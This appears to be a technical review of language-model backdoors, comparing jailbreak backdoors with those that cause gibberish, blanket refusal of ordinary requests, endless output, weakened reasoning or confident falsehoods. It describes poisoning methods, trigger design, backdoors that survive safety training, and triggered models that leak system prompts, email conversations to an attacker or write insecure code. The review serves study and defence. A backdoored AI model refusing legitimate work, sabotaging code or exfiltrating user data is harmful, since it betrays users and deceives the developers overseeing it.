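# Language-model backdoors that degrade performance or induce hallucinations, compared with harmful-content backdoors

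## What a backdoor is and what it can be made to do

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour chosen by an attacker, which the model learns in training and shows only under a particular condition, the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its owner expects, so ordinary testing gives the owner no reason for suspicion. According to *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026), Gu and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in computer vision, and Kurita and colleagues later extended it to language.

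Much of the research on language-model backdoors concerns those that release harmful content, such as instructions that a safety-trained model would otherwise refuse to give. The same mechanism can also make a triggered model output gibberish, reason less well than it is able to, or state falsehoods confidently.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. A developer trains a small open model to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user includes a wrong guess. An attacker adds a short phrase to a fraction of the training examples and changes the answers in those examples to match the user's guess. If a user then asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the trained model answers Quito when the question contains the phrase and Lima when it doesn't.

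### How a backdoor gets into a model

Developers build a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text from the tokens before it. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss, which is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that actually came next. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses, and preference training, in which people or other models judge which of several responses is better.

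An attacker can interfere in either phase. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback among the stages where poisoning can occur. Poisoned documents can enter pretraining through text that the developer collects from public sources. The backdoor must then survive all later training. A backdoor's persistence is whether it still works after later training on clean data. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A short fixed phrase makes the model switch from English to French.

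Planting a backdoor through fine-tuning data is easier, because the datasets are much smaller and less training follows. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that attackers often target this phase. The attacker may be a data supplier who never touches the model, in which case the model's owner unknowingly installs the backdoor by training on the supplied examples.

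The attacker can also distribute a compromised model instead of tampering with other people's data. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, describes adversaries who train a backdoored model on their own machines and release it on a public platform such as Hugging Face. Some methods write the association between trigger and behaviour directly into the weights, without training on poisoned examples.

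An attacker can put a backdoor in an adapter instead of a complete model. Many developers fine-tune with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. In the most common method, LoRA, the new weight matrix is $W' = W + AB$, where $W$ stays fixed and training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 8, $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. People share adapters as separate files, and a user who adds a poisoned adapter to a clean model gets a backdoored model.

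Surveys of backdoors often also include attacks in which the adversary puts misleading worked examples or instructions into the prompt. These attacks leave the model's weights unchanged, so they are closer to prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in a model's input) than to a backdoor in the sense above.

### The training objective

A backdoor has to satisfy two demands at once, and researchers usually write them as a single quantity for training to minimise. In the notation of Li and colleagues in *BackdoorLLM*, slightly simplified, the backdoored weights are

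$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_c), y_c) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_b), y_b)\,\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The pair $(x_c, y_c)$ is a clean prompt and its proper response, so the first term trains the model to keep its normal answers. The pair $(x_b, y_b)$ is a triggered prompt and the response the attacker wants. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker's term counts. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses the same two-part form for attacks by poisoning and fine-tuning, and treats direct weight editing as another way to get the same result.

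An attacker who trains the model can choose $\lambda$, but one who only supplies data cannot, because the model's owner applies the same ordinary loss to every example. The share of poisoned examples then determines $\lambda$. If that share is $\alpha$, the average loss is $(1-\alpha)$ times the clean loss plus $\alpha$ times the poisoned loss, which is equivalent to setting $\lambda = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. At 2% poisoned data, $\lambda$ is about 0.02.

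Such a small weight can be enough because the two terms need not conflict. If the trigger is a string that never appears in the clean data, no clean example trains the model against the backdoor behavior. The attack is harder when the trigger is a common topic or an ordinary input length, because some clean examples will contain the trigger and show the model behaving normally.

The share $\alpha$ is the poisoning rate. The same number of poisoned documents gives a different rate in datasets of different sizes. For example, 100 poisoned examples are 1% of a fine-tuning set of 10,000 but 0.001% of a collection of 10 million. Whether an attack's success depends on the rate or the absolute number is an empirical question, and the answer affects how much data an attacker must poison.

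### Attack success rate and clean performance

Each half of the objective has its own measure. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test prompts on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. Clean performance is how well the backdoored model does on prompts without the trigger. The table below uses invented numbers for an attacker who wants the model to produce gibberish. Each model gets the same 200 questions twice, once with the trigger and once without it.

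| Model | Gibberish, trigger present (attack success rate) | Gibberish, trigger absent | Correct answers, trigger absent (clean performance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0 of 200 (0%) | 0 of 200 (0%) | 176 of 200 (88%) |
| Working backdoor | 190 of 200 (95%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 174 of 200 (87%) |
| Badly made backdoor | 196 of 200 (98%) | 44 of 200 (22%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| Poisoned without a trigger | 188 of 200 (94%) | 190 of 200 (95%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |

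The badly made backdoor has the highest success rate in the table, but it is the worse attack because the model's owner would soon notice that a fifth of ordinary questions produce nonsense. The last row shows triggerless poisoning, which changes behaviour for every user. In practice, such poisoning is often limited to one subject, such as a drug or a company, so everyone who asks about that subject gets the altered answer and other answers are unaffected.

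The middle column matters more than it may seem to, because some models already show the attacker's behaviour. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li and colleagues tested backdoors for jailbreaking, that is, for getting a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. With a single-word trigger, a backdoored Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 89.8% of the harmful requests. That sounds like a powerful attack, but the original model had complied with more than 83% of them with no backdoor at all. A backdoor that made the same model refuse harmless requests reached 92.1%, from a starting point of 0.1%. The second figure is almost entirely the work of the backdoor, and the first mostly is not. (These models date from before 2025, and their figures are of historical interest only as a guide to how vulnerable current systems are.)

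Measuring a success rate also means classifying each response as either showing the behaviour or not. This works for refusals and gibberish, but less well when the attacker wants answers that are slightly worse or somewhat longer. Researchers then need a graded measure. For example, in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide the average length of a model's triggered responses by the average length of its untriggered ones.

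### Triggers and who supplies them

The simplest trigger is a rare string, such as an odd word, a code or a sequence of characters that people do not type by chance. It lets the attacker decide exactly when the backdoor activates, but the attacker has to supply the string, either by querying the model directly or by getting it into text that somebody else gives the model.

A topic can also be a trigger. The backdoor then activates whenever a prompt concerns a certain company, person or subject, however the user words it, so anyone with an honest question about the topic sets it off.

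An attacker can also tie the behaviour to a writing style or a way of phrasing an instruction, which Zhao and colleagues consider stealthier than inserted characters. In a study of response length, Li and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training examples that asked for a brief summary, so that one everyday wording of the request led to a long summary. The effect spread to other everyday wordings with the same meaning, so a user could activate the backdoor just by asking for a brief summary in the usual way. Clean models also wrote more when the wording changed, but the poisoned models' summaries grew significantly longer, approaching the length that the models produced when asked to be verbose.

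An input's length can also trigger a backdoor, without any particular words. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, encode the position of each token, so the model has information about length. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to change behaviour when an input's length passed a threshold, fell within a range or matched an exact value. An exact length suits an attacker who writes the input personally and knows how the model divides text into tokens. A threshold tolerates some error, and an ordinary conversation will cross it if it goes on for long enough. Wen and colleagues showed such a conversation triggering a malicious tool call (a command from the model to outside software), though they present this as a proof of concept rather than a dependable way to steal data. They also built a backdoor that required both a length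 condition and a text trigger.

An attacker who uses a topic, a common phrasing or a length threshold as the trigger needs to control only the training data, because unsuspecting users supply the trigger in their prompts. This differs from an older view of the threat. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes backdoor attacks on predictive systems as the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the test data.

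In practice, an attacker who wants a backdoor to degrade a model's answers must either choose a trigger condition that the victim will meet or place the trigger in material that the victim's model will read. Someone who wants forbidden instructions has a reason to type the trigger for a harmful-content backdoor, but a user gains little by typing a phrase that spoils their own answer.

### Four objectives

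The objective is what the attacker wants the model to do once the trigger is present. Researchers have studied many, including biased opinions, leaked instructions and irrelevant replies. The comparison between harmful content and degraded performance turns on four:

- A harmful-content backdoor produces output that safety training would have the model refuse, or abusive text.
- A denial-of-service backdoor makes the output useless or ruinously long. The model may return gibberish, refuse every request or fail to stop.
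- An ability-degradation backdoor lowers the quality of answers that remain fluent, for instance by weakening the model's reasoning or writing.
- A hallucination backdoor makes the model assert falsehoods fluently and with confidence.

Perplexity helps to separate gibberish from the other three. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to each token, so less probable text has higher perplexity. If a model gives each token of a passage a probability of one in twenty, the passage has a perplexity of 20. Tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 typically have a perplexity of 50,000 or more. But a passage with a weak argument or a false date can have the same perplexity as good prose.

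Weaker answers and falsehoods are harder to separate, because a model that reasons badly will reach wrong conclusions, and a wrong answer to a sum is a false statement. The two kinds of backdoor can usefully be distinguished by what the attacker trained for. An ability-degradation backdoor weakens a skill, which leads to errors in any task that needs it, while a hallucination backdoor makes the model state something false directly. In Khilar's example, the model has learned the correct capital but gives another one.

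Security specialists classify attacks by the property they violate, such as availability or integrity. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define an availability breakdown as interference that disrupts timely and reliable access to a system, and an integrity violation as an attack that makes the system perform against its intended purpose and produce what the adversary wants. Both definitions come from the part of the taxonomy on predictive systems, but its index for generative AI uses the same two headings. The index lists backdoor poisoning under integrity and privacy, not availability.

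Elham Tabassi of NIST explained in GovCIO Media's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats* that availability poisoning degrades a model on all inputs, while backdoors are stealthier and affect a small set of inputs. By that distinction, all four objectives are integrity violations. Hallucination and ability-degradation backdoors fit this category well because the service keeps running but its output can no longer be trusted.

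Denial-of-service backdoors fit badly into Tabassi's distinction between integrity and availability attacks, which is based on how many inputs an attack affects. A user whose every request meets the trigger condition has lost access to the model, even if it works perfectly for everyone else. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li and colleagues therefore call triggered refusal a form of denial of service, a label based on what the affected user loses. A denial-of-service backdoor is best understood as an integrity attack that results in a loss of availability.

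A user who works with the attacker and types a trigger to get harmful instructions is misusing the model in much the same way as someone who jailbreaks it with a prompt. Yet the NIST index lists only prompt injection under its separate heading for misuse.

### Trigger and objective are separate choices

An attacker can in principle combine any of these triggers with any of these objectives. Wen and colleagues used input length as the trigger for wrong classifications, the disclosure of hidden instructions and malicious tool calls. *BackdoorLLM* tested each of five triggers with each of four objectives, which lets readers compare how much each choice affects the result. The table gives some of the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model. Each cell shows the attack success rate with the trigger, then the rate without it. Sentiment steering means slanting the tone of a response for or against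 a subject.

| Trigger | Sentiment steering | Refusal of harmless requests | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single word | 65.0% / 3.4% | 94.5% / 2.5% | 87.9% / 35.4% |
| A topic | 13.8% / 1.7% | 99.0% / 0.5% | 81.8% / 38.4% |
| Several words that must all appear | 63.3% / 0.1% | 82.2% / 0.5% | 84.9% / 27.3% |

The topic trigger was the best of the three for refusal and by far the worst for steering. A reader who saw only the topic-trigger results would conclude that refusal is about seven times easier to implant than steering, but with the single-word trigger the ratio is about one and a half. The model also matters, since on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 the topic trigger steered sentiment in 81.7% of cases. Published studies of different objectives seldom use the same trigger, model and poisoning rate, so a gap between their success rates may have little to do with the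 objectives.

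## Harmful content and the other objectives usually studied

Backdoor benchmarks tend to cover similar objectives. The benchmark by Li and colleagues includes jailbreaking, sentiment steering, refusal, and wrong labels in a sentiment-classification task. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, covers jailbreaking through the removal of refusals, negative sentiment in general, negative sentiment about one named person, and the labelling of harmful prompts as safe. Only the refusal objective is meant to make the model useless to its user, and neither benchmark includes backdoors that make a model reason badly or invent facts. Both include jailbreaking, which researchers usually use as the standard for comparing other objectives.

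### Jailbreak backdoors

A jailbreak backdoor switches off a model's refusals when the trigger is present. Rando and Tramèr planted one through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) (*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, 2023). In this form of preference training, the developer trains a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, on people's choices between pairs of responses. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, here PPO (proximal policy optimisation), then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher.

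The attacker in this study is one of the people making the comparisons. The attacker writes prompts that ask for something harmful, adds the trigger, and marks the more harmful response as the better one. If $r(p, x)$ is the reward model's score for response $x$ to prompt $p$, and $t$ is the trigger, the attacker wants

$$r(p, x_{\text{safe}}) > r(p, x_{\text{harmful}}) \quad\text{and}\quad r(p+t, x_{\text{harmful}}) > r(p+t, x_{\text{safe}})$$

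Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by altering part of an open dataset from Anthropic, which has about 42,500 harmlessness comparisons. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the smaller reward model scored the safe response higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Poisoning rate | Safe response preferred, no trigger | Safe response preferred, trigger present |
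|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

About 212 poisoned comparisons (0.5%) were enough to stop the reward model from scoring safe responses above harmful ones when the trigger was present. At 5%, it scored the harmful response higher more than 70% of the time. Its accuracy without the trigger did not fall at any poisoning rate, so a standard test would not have exposed the attack. Six other triggers worked about as well, including a single-token one.

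Carrying the backdoor over to the chat model was much harder. Rando and Tramèr gave the finished models 224 prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the responses with a clean reward model. At both model sizes, the backdoor appeared only when the attacker poisoned 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 comparisons. The attacker has only indirect influence in RLHF because the model generates its own responses during PPO and the reward model scores them, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning the attacker can write the exact response that the model should learn. Poisoning 3% was enough when PPO ran for twice as long, though the backdoor was weaker. It was also enough when the attacker poisoned only conversations about one harmful subject, though the backdoor then worked poorly on other subjects.

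The attack needs extra data but produces a more general backdoor. The trigger worked on harmful requests unlike any in the poisoned data. The backdoor did not generalise in this way when Rando and Tramèr used the same data for supervised fine-tuning alone.

The experiment also assumed that the developer would use the same prompts for the reward model and PPO, and that nobody would check the labels. A developer cannot find the poisoned examples just by searching for harmful prompts, because a harmlessness dataset is supposed to contain harmful prompts.

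Other training methods can need less poison. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of triggered responses from 1 to 5. Poisoning 4% of the comparisons at random produced an average score of 3.43 after five passes through the data. Poisoning the 0.5% with the most influence on training produced almost the same score, 3.42, while poisoning a random 0.5% produced only 2.26. To find the most influential comparisons, the attacker must first train a model on a clean copy of the data. The selection also transfers poorly between models, since the most influential examples for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma.

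Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried to make a model harmful for every user, without a trigger. On Mistral 7B, randomly chosen poisoned data with a trigger worked better than carefully selected poisoned data without one. A trigger therefore makes harmful behaviour easier to teach, because the model can link the behaviour to one fixed pattern.

All of these models date from before 2025. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) extended jailbreak backdoors to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of the answer replaces human judgement.

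### Sleeper Agents and later safety training

Rando and Tramèr poisoned the safety training itself. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues asked whether safety training could remove an existing backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the two kinds of backdoored model they built. One responded with a short hostile phrase to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. The other wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year as the current year, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the following year. With the later year, its code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

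Hubinger and colleagues then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that cause bad behaviour and training the model to respond well to them. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more exactly. Prompts that only resembled the trigger then stopped producing the bad behaviour, which *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a false impression of safety.

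The backdoors lasted best in the largest models that Hubinger and colleagues tested. This is consistent with Rando and Tramèr's finding that 7- and 13-billion-parameter models needed the same poisoning rate, because that finding concerns planting a backdoor rather than preserving it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and followed the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Attack success rose with model size throughout. The researchers hypothesize that larger models are better at retaining a rare association while they learn other things.

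*Sleeper Agents* showed that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not that backdoors usually do. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), later fine-tuning erases some backdoors in agents (models that act through software tools), weakens some and leaves others intact. That study used backdoors that nobody had optimised to last.

### What harmful-content backdoors have in common

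A jailbreak backdoor normally needs what Wen and colleagues call a colluding user, someone who is the attacker or works with the attacker, and that user must also ask for something harmful. An ordinary user who accidentally typed the trigger while asking for a recipe would still get a recipe. The hostile phrase in *Sleeper Agents* is an exception, since it would appear for anyone whose prompt contained the trigger, whatever they asked.

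Harmful output also breaks rules that developers have already written down, so a classifier can check for it. *Backdoors in RLVR* measured success with the automatic judges from three public benchmarks, JailbreakBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. A developer can run a similar check on a model's output without knowing the trigger, or even that one exists. The hostile phrase is even easier to check for. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) rebuilt that backdoor to test a defence, and counted the defence as successful if one particular word no longer appeared in the response.

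Some defences also require the defender to specify the bad behaviour in advance. *BEEAR* (2024) presents a method for removing safety backdoors that does not require knowing the trigger but does require a small set of behaviours defined by the defender. A developer can describe compliance with a harmful request much more easily than an answer that is somewhat worse than the model could have given.

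Automatic judges can still overstate the success of a jailbreak. StrongREJECT scores both a model's willingness to help and its ability to do so, because earlier evaluations counted low-quality responses as successes. A model that agrees to a harmful request and then gives useless instructions has broken its policy without helping the attacker much.

### Steering opinion

An attacker may want a model to keep its refusals and skills but favour one side of an argument. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, trained models to answer as if the user had added an instruction that the user never wrote. If $X_t$ is the set of prompts on the attacker's chosen topic and $p$ is the hidden instruction, the model's behaviour is

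$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \text{ followed by } p & \text{if } x \in X_t \\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers poisoned 520 (1%) of the 52,000 training examples for Alpaca, an early assistant with 7 billion parameters. They then asked it 200 open-ended questions about each topic. ChatGPT classified the sentiment of the responses, and GPT-4 rated their quality from 1 to 10.

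| Topic | Negative responses, clean model | Negative responses, backdoored model | Quality, clean model | Quality, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | 7.4 | 6.4 |

Twenty-six poisoned examples (0.05%) were enough to raise the rate of negative responses about Biden from 0% to 26%. Yan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI was the easiest topic to steer because the pretraining data contained relatively little about it, whereas abortion had long been debated. Adding more poisoned examples did not raise the rates much beyond those in the table, probably because some questions, such as a request to list someone's achievements, leave little room for a negative answer.

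Quality on general questions hardly changed, but it fell on the steered topics. The bias itself probably caused this fall, rather than damage to the model's abilities. When the researchers openly gave the same instruction about Biden to the stronger model that had written the poisoned answers, its quality score fell by 2.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the backdoored Alpaca. A fall in quality therefore does not prove that an attacker meant to degrade the model. Yan and colleagues also found the bias hard to spot from the responses alone.

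Because the trigger is a topic, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they use "backdoor" loosely and that "targeted poisoning" would be a stricter name for their attack. For users, the attack has the same effect as triggerless poisoning limited to one subject.

"Sentiment steering" can also refer to something much cruder. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), a study of backdoor removal, takes its steering data from Li and colleagues' benchmark, and the poisoned responses in that data contain a fixed insult. Such a backdoor produces abusive text that a keyword search would catch, so its success rate is weak evidence of how easily an attacker could slant an argument.

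### Leaking instructions and calling tools

Developers often place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before a user's conversation. Wen and colleagues trained a model to reveal its system prompt once the input reached a certain length. The model also revealed system prompts it had not seen in training, including random strings of characters, though less reliably. It had learned to repeat whatever system prompt it was given, so the attack would also work on one that a company wrote after installing the model.

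The backdoor sometimes activated just below the length threshold. With the threshold set at 64 tokens, the model leaked its instructions in 15% of tests at 60 tokens and in all tests at 67. Wen and colleagues attribute this to transformers' position encoding, which gives neighbouring positions similar representations.

They investigated the trigger further in a text classifier with a threshold of 90 tokens. They left short inputs unchanged and altered only the position numbers the model received. When they added the same amount to every number, the model still gave the attacker's label at its natural rate of 24.2%. Doubling the spacing between the numbers raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling it raised the rate to 100%. The backdoor therefore responded to the apparent distance between tokens rather than the number of tokens.

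In another classification test, Wen and colleagues added 100 clean examples that met the trigger condition to see whether this would weaken the backdoor. The success rate was still 94.9% when the trigger was a length threshold, but only 78.1% when it was an exact length. The prompt-leaking backdoor partly survived fine-tuning on an unrelated news-classification task. It still worked about 40% of the time, and the model classified news about as well as a clean model.

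To test tool calls, Wen and colleagues simulated ordinary conversations with a model that could send email. The backdoored model was supposed to email the conversation to the attacker once it had grown long enough. It did so in 1% of trials below 500 tokens, 37% between 500 and 700, and 75% at 700 or more. The last figure comes from only 32 trials. The researchers counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens matched, and they did not assume that the surrounding software would carry out every call.

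Fine-tuning can plant tool-use backdoors with few examples. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), 100 poisoned examples, or 2.5% of the data, gave a success rate of 97.13%. The rate was only 1.02% with 80 examples and zero with 40. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes an agent that reads a user's details from its memory and sends them out in search requests that look normal.

A content classifier is poorly suited to catching these attacks because a system prompt is usually harmless text, and agents normally send emails and run searches. The developer has to check whether the information should have gone to that recipient, which requires knowing the user's wishes and the system's permissions.

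### Whether insecure code is harmful content

The insecure code in *Sleeper Agents* could be classified as either harmful content or degraded performance. A model would probably refuse an open request to hide an exploitable flaw in somebody else's program, which suggests harmful content. But the victim asked for a normal program and received a worse one than the model could have written, which suggests degraded performance. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) covers both with the phrase "defective, vulnerable, or otherwise unsafe code".

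Testing whether a program works does not show whether it is secure, because insecure code can still work. Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca to insert a harmless extra line into Python programs. The line appeared in 39.6% of its answers to a standard set of programming problems, yet the model solved 12.8% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 9.8% for the clean model. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) notes that attackers alter code without changing its function, so test cases may not expose the change.

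The security and general quality of generated code can also decline together. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The model produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no political or other context. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the task. In one example with a similar prompt, the model wrote passwords or keys directly into the program, handled user data insecurely, and produced invalid PHP, but claimed that the result followed best practice.

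CrowdStrike, a security company, did not show that anyone had planted a backdoor, and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that the insecure code may be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow political rules. An automatic judge scored the code and was 91% accurate on a sample checked by a person. Each of the 121 prompt variations produced only 250 responses, so the pattern across several politically sensitive terms is better evidence than any single comparison of two percentages.

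Backdoors that make a model write insecure code can reasonably be classified by what the attacker trained the model to do. Inserting one particular flaw for the attacker to exploit is sabotage, and has more in common with a malicious tool call than with a jailbreak. Making the model's code less secure in general is ability degradation. Both harm a user who asked for something legitimate, and finding the problem takes a security review of the code rather than a check against a content policy.

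## Backdoors that make the output unusable

Denial-of-service backdoors take four forms. When the trigger is present, the model may output gibberish, refuse every request, keep writing until the surrounding software cuts it off, or reason at needless length before giving a normal answer.

Much of the research on denial of service in language models concerns hostile prompts. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) puts denial of service in a different category from attacks on training, such as backdoors. A denial-of-service backdoor belongs in both categories, because the attacker interferes with training but the harm comes only when somebody runs the model.

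### Gibberish

Researchers can recognise random text by its perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens, the formula is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$ is the probability that a language model gives to token $i$ after reading the tokens before it. This is the same as dividing 1 by the geometric mean of the probabilities, so a perplexity of 100 means an average token probability of 1%. For example, suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 10%, 1%, 1% and 0.1%. Their product is $10^{-8}$, the fourth root of that is 0.01, and the perplexity is 100. The ordinary mean of the four numbers is about 3%, which would make the text look more predictable than it is.

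To test for a gibberish backdoor, a researcher can have the suspect model continue the same passages with and without the trigger, then use a clean model to calculate the perplexity of each continuation. The backdoor works if perplexity rises sharply only when the trigger is present. This test needs no human judge, but it misses some useless text, such as one word repeated over and over. The clean model soon assigns each repetition a high probability, and at 90% per token the perplexity is only 1.1, lower than that of ordinary prose. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) mentions an earlier attack that made a model output random tokens or repeat its trigger phrase. The test would detect the random tokens but probably not the repetition.

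Researchers favour gibberish largely because they can measure it on a pretrained model without fine-tuning. A pretrained model has not yet learned to refuse requests, so a jailbreak backdoor has no refusals to disable until after post-training. If the backdoor then fails, the researcher must work out whether the model never learned it or post-training erased it. A gibberish test avoids this problem and can be run at any point during pretraining. This helped in the 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor.

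This convenience doesn't show that attackers would want a gibberish backdoor. Nonsense alerts the first user who sees it and looks odd in the training data. Shu and colleagues ruled out random text in their attacks because they wanted poisoned examples that a human reviewer would accept. Experiments with gibberish are therefore better evidence of how readily a model learns to associate a trigger with a behaviour than of what an attacker is likely to do.

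### Blanket refusal

A refusal is fluent, and users are accustomed to seeing assistants refuse. A poisoned model that declines ordinary requests may therefore look merely cautious.

Shu and colleagues tested this with AutoPoison, their automated method for producing poisoned examples. They had GPT-3.5-turbo write plausible reasons for declining ordinary requests, and replaced the proper responses with these refusals. For comparison, they made a dataset in which every poisoned response was the same stock refusal. They then fine-tuned three OPT models, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on 52,000 examples, of which they poisoned between 1% and 10%. They tested the models on about 15,000 instructions written by people.

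The attack has no trigger, so it is poisoning rather than a backdoor. It shows what a model does after learning to refuse, but not whether an attacker could limit the refusals to particular prompts. The refusal backdoors in BackdoorLLM show that attackers can limit them this way.

Refusals can be hard to count because a model may apologise and then answer anyway. Shu and colleagues counted only "informative" refusals, which decline the request and give a reason, and used GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge. Models trained on the varied refusals produced new ones for instructions they had not seen. One model declined to name the largest US state, claiming it had no access to current information. Models trained on the stock refusal gave fewer informative refusals as the poisoning rate rose, because the stock message contains no specific reason. Because this measure favours persuasive refusals, a model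 that answered every request with the stock message would score low despite being useless to its user.

Perplexity does little to distinguish the refusals from the original responses. Measured with another language model, the original responses had a perplexity of 3.90 and the generated refusals 3.68, so the refusals were slightly more predictable than the text they replaced. The stock refusal had a perplexity of 8.32, still far below that of random text. The 1.3-billion-parameter model learned to refuse faster than the smaller and larger models, so the experiment shows no simple relation between size and vulnerability. All of these models date from before 2025.

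### Output that does not stop

A model normally ends its response by producing a special marker, and the software then stops generating text. The software also stops when the response reaches a length limit.

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, first tried to get extremely long output just by asking. They gave seven models 125 prompts requesting things like thousands of repetitions of a word or thousands of lines of code. The responses averaged less than 2,000 tokens, because the models refused or stopped early. The researchers suspected that a model's responses can't be much longer than the longest ones in its fine-tuning data. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten examples, one of which had a long, repetitive response. The longer that response was, the more the model wrote when asked to repeat something.

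They then made the poisoned response as long as the service allowed. After fine-tuning on ten clean examples, GPT-4o's responses to 100 requests for repetition averaged 489 tokens. With one poisoned example among the ten, they averaged 16,384 tokens, the maximum. GPT-4o mini's average rose from 584 tokens to the same maximum. Fine-tuning cost less than a dollar, and the quality of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions did not change.

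One poisoned example in ten is a poisoning rate of 10%, so this result does not show that a single example would work in a dataset of thousands. The effect was also limited to explicit requests for repetition, which ordinary users seldom make. The poisoned models repeated the right words, but not the requested number of times. A single poisoned example that asked for a long article or a long program did not work. The prompt itself requests a long output, so the attack mostly removes a limit that fine-tuning had imposed.

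Gao and colleagues also built true backdoors, in which a hidden trigger made a model respond to ordinary questions without stopping. Here they assumed an attacker who trains the model and publishes it. They poisoned 1% of the fine-tuning data and tried two designs. One changed only the data by adding responses that follow a simple pattern and never reach the end marker. The other changed the training loss to make the end marker less probable. The table shows the average response length in tokens, capped at 16,384. The figures for poisoned data are for the version that used repetition as its pattern.

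| Model | Clean model, trigger present | Poisoned data, trigger present | Altered loss, trigger present | Altered loss, trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 135 | 4,485 | 16,384 | 133 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 117 | 4,276 | 13,658 | 147 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 153 | 8,349 | 15,566 | 164 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 125 | 9,636 | 16,384 | 137 |

Control over training made the attack much stronger, but poisoned data alone still made responses more than 30 times longer. Without the trigger, the length and quality of the responses stayed close to those of the clean models. An average of exactly 16,384 means that every response ran into the limit, so a lower limit would have reduced the damage. (These models date from 2023 and 2024.)

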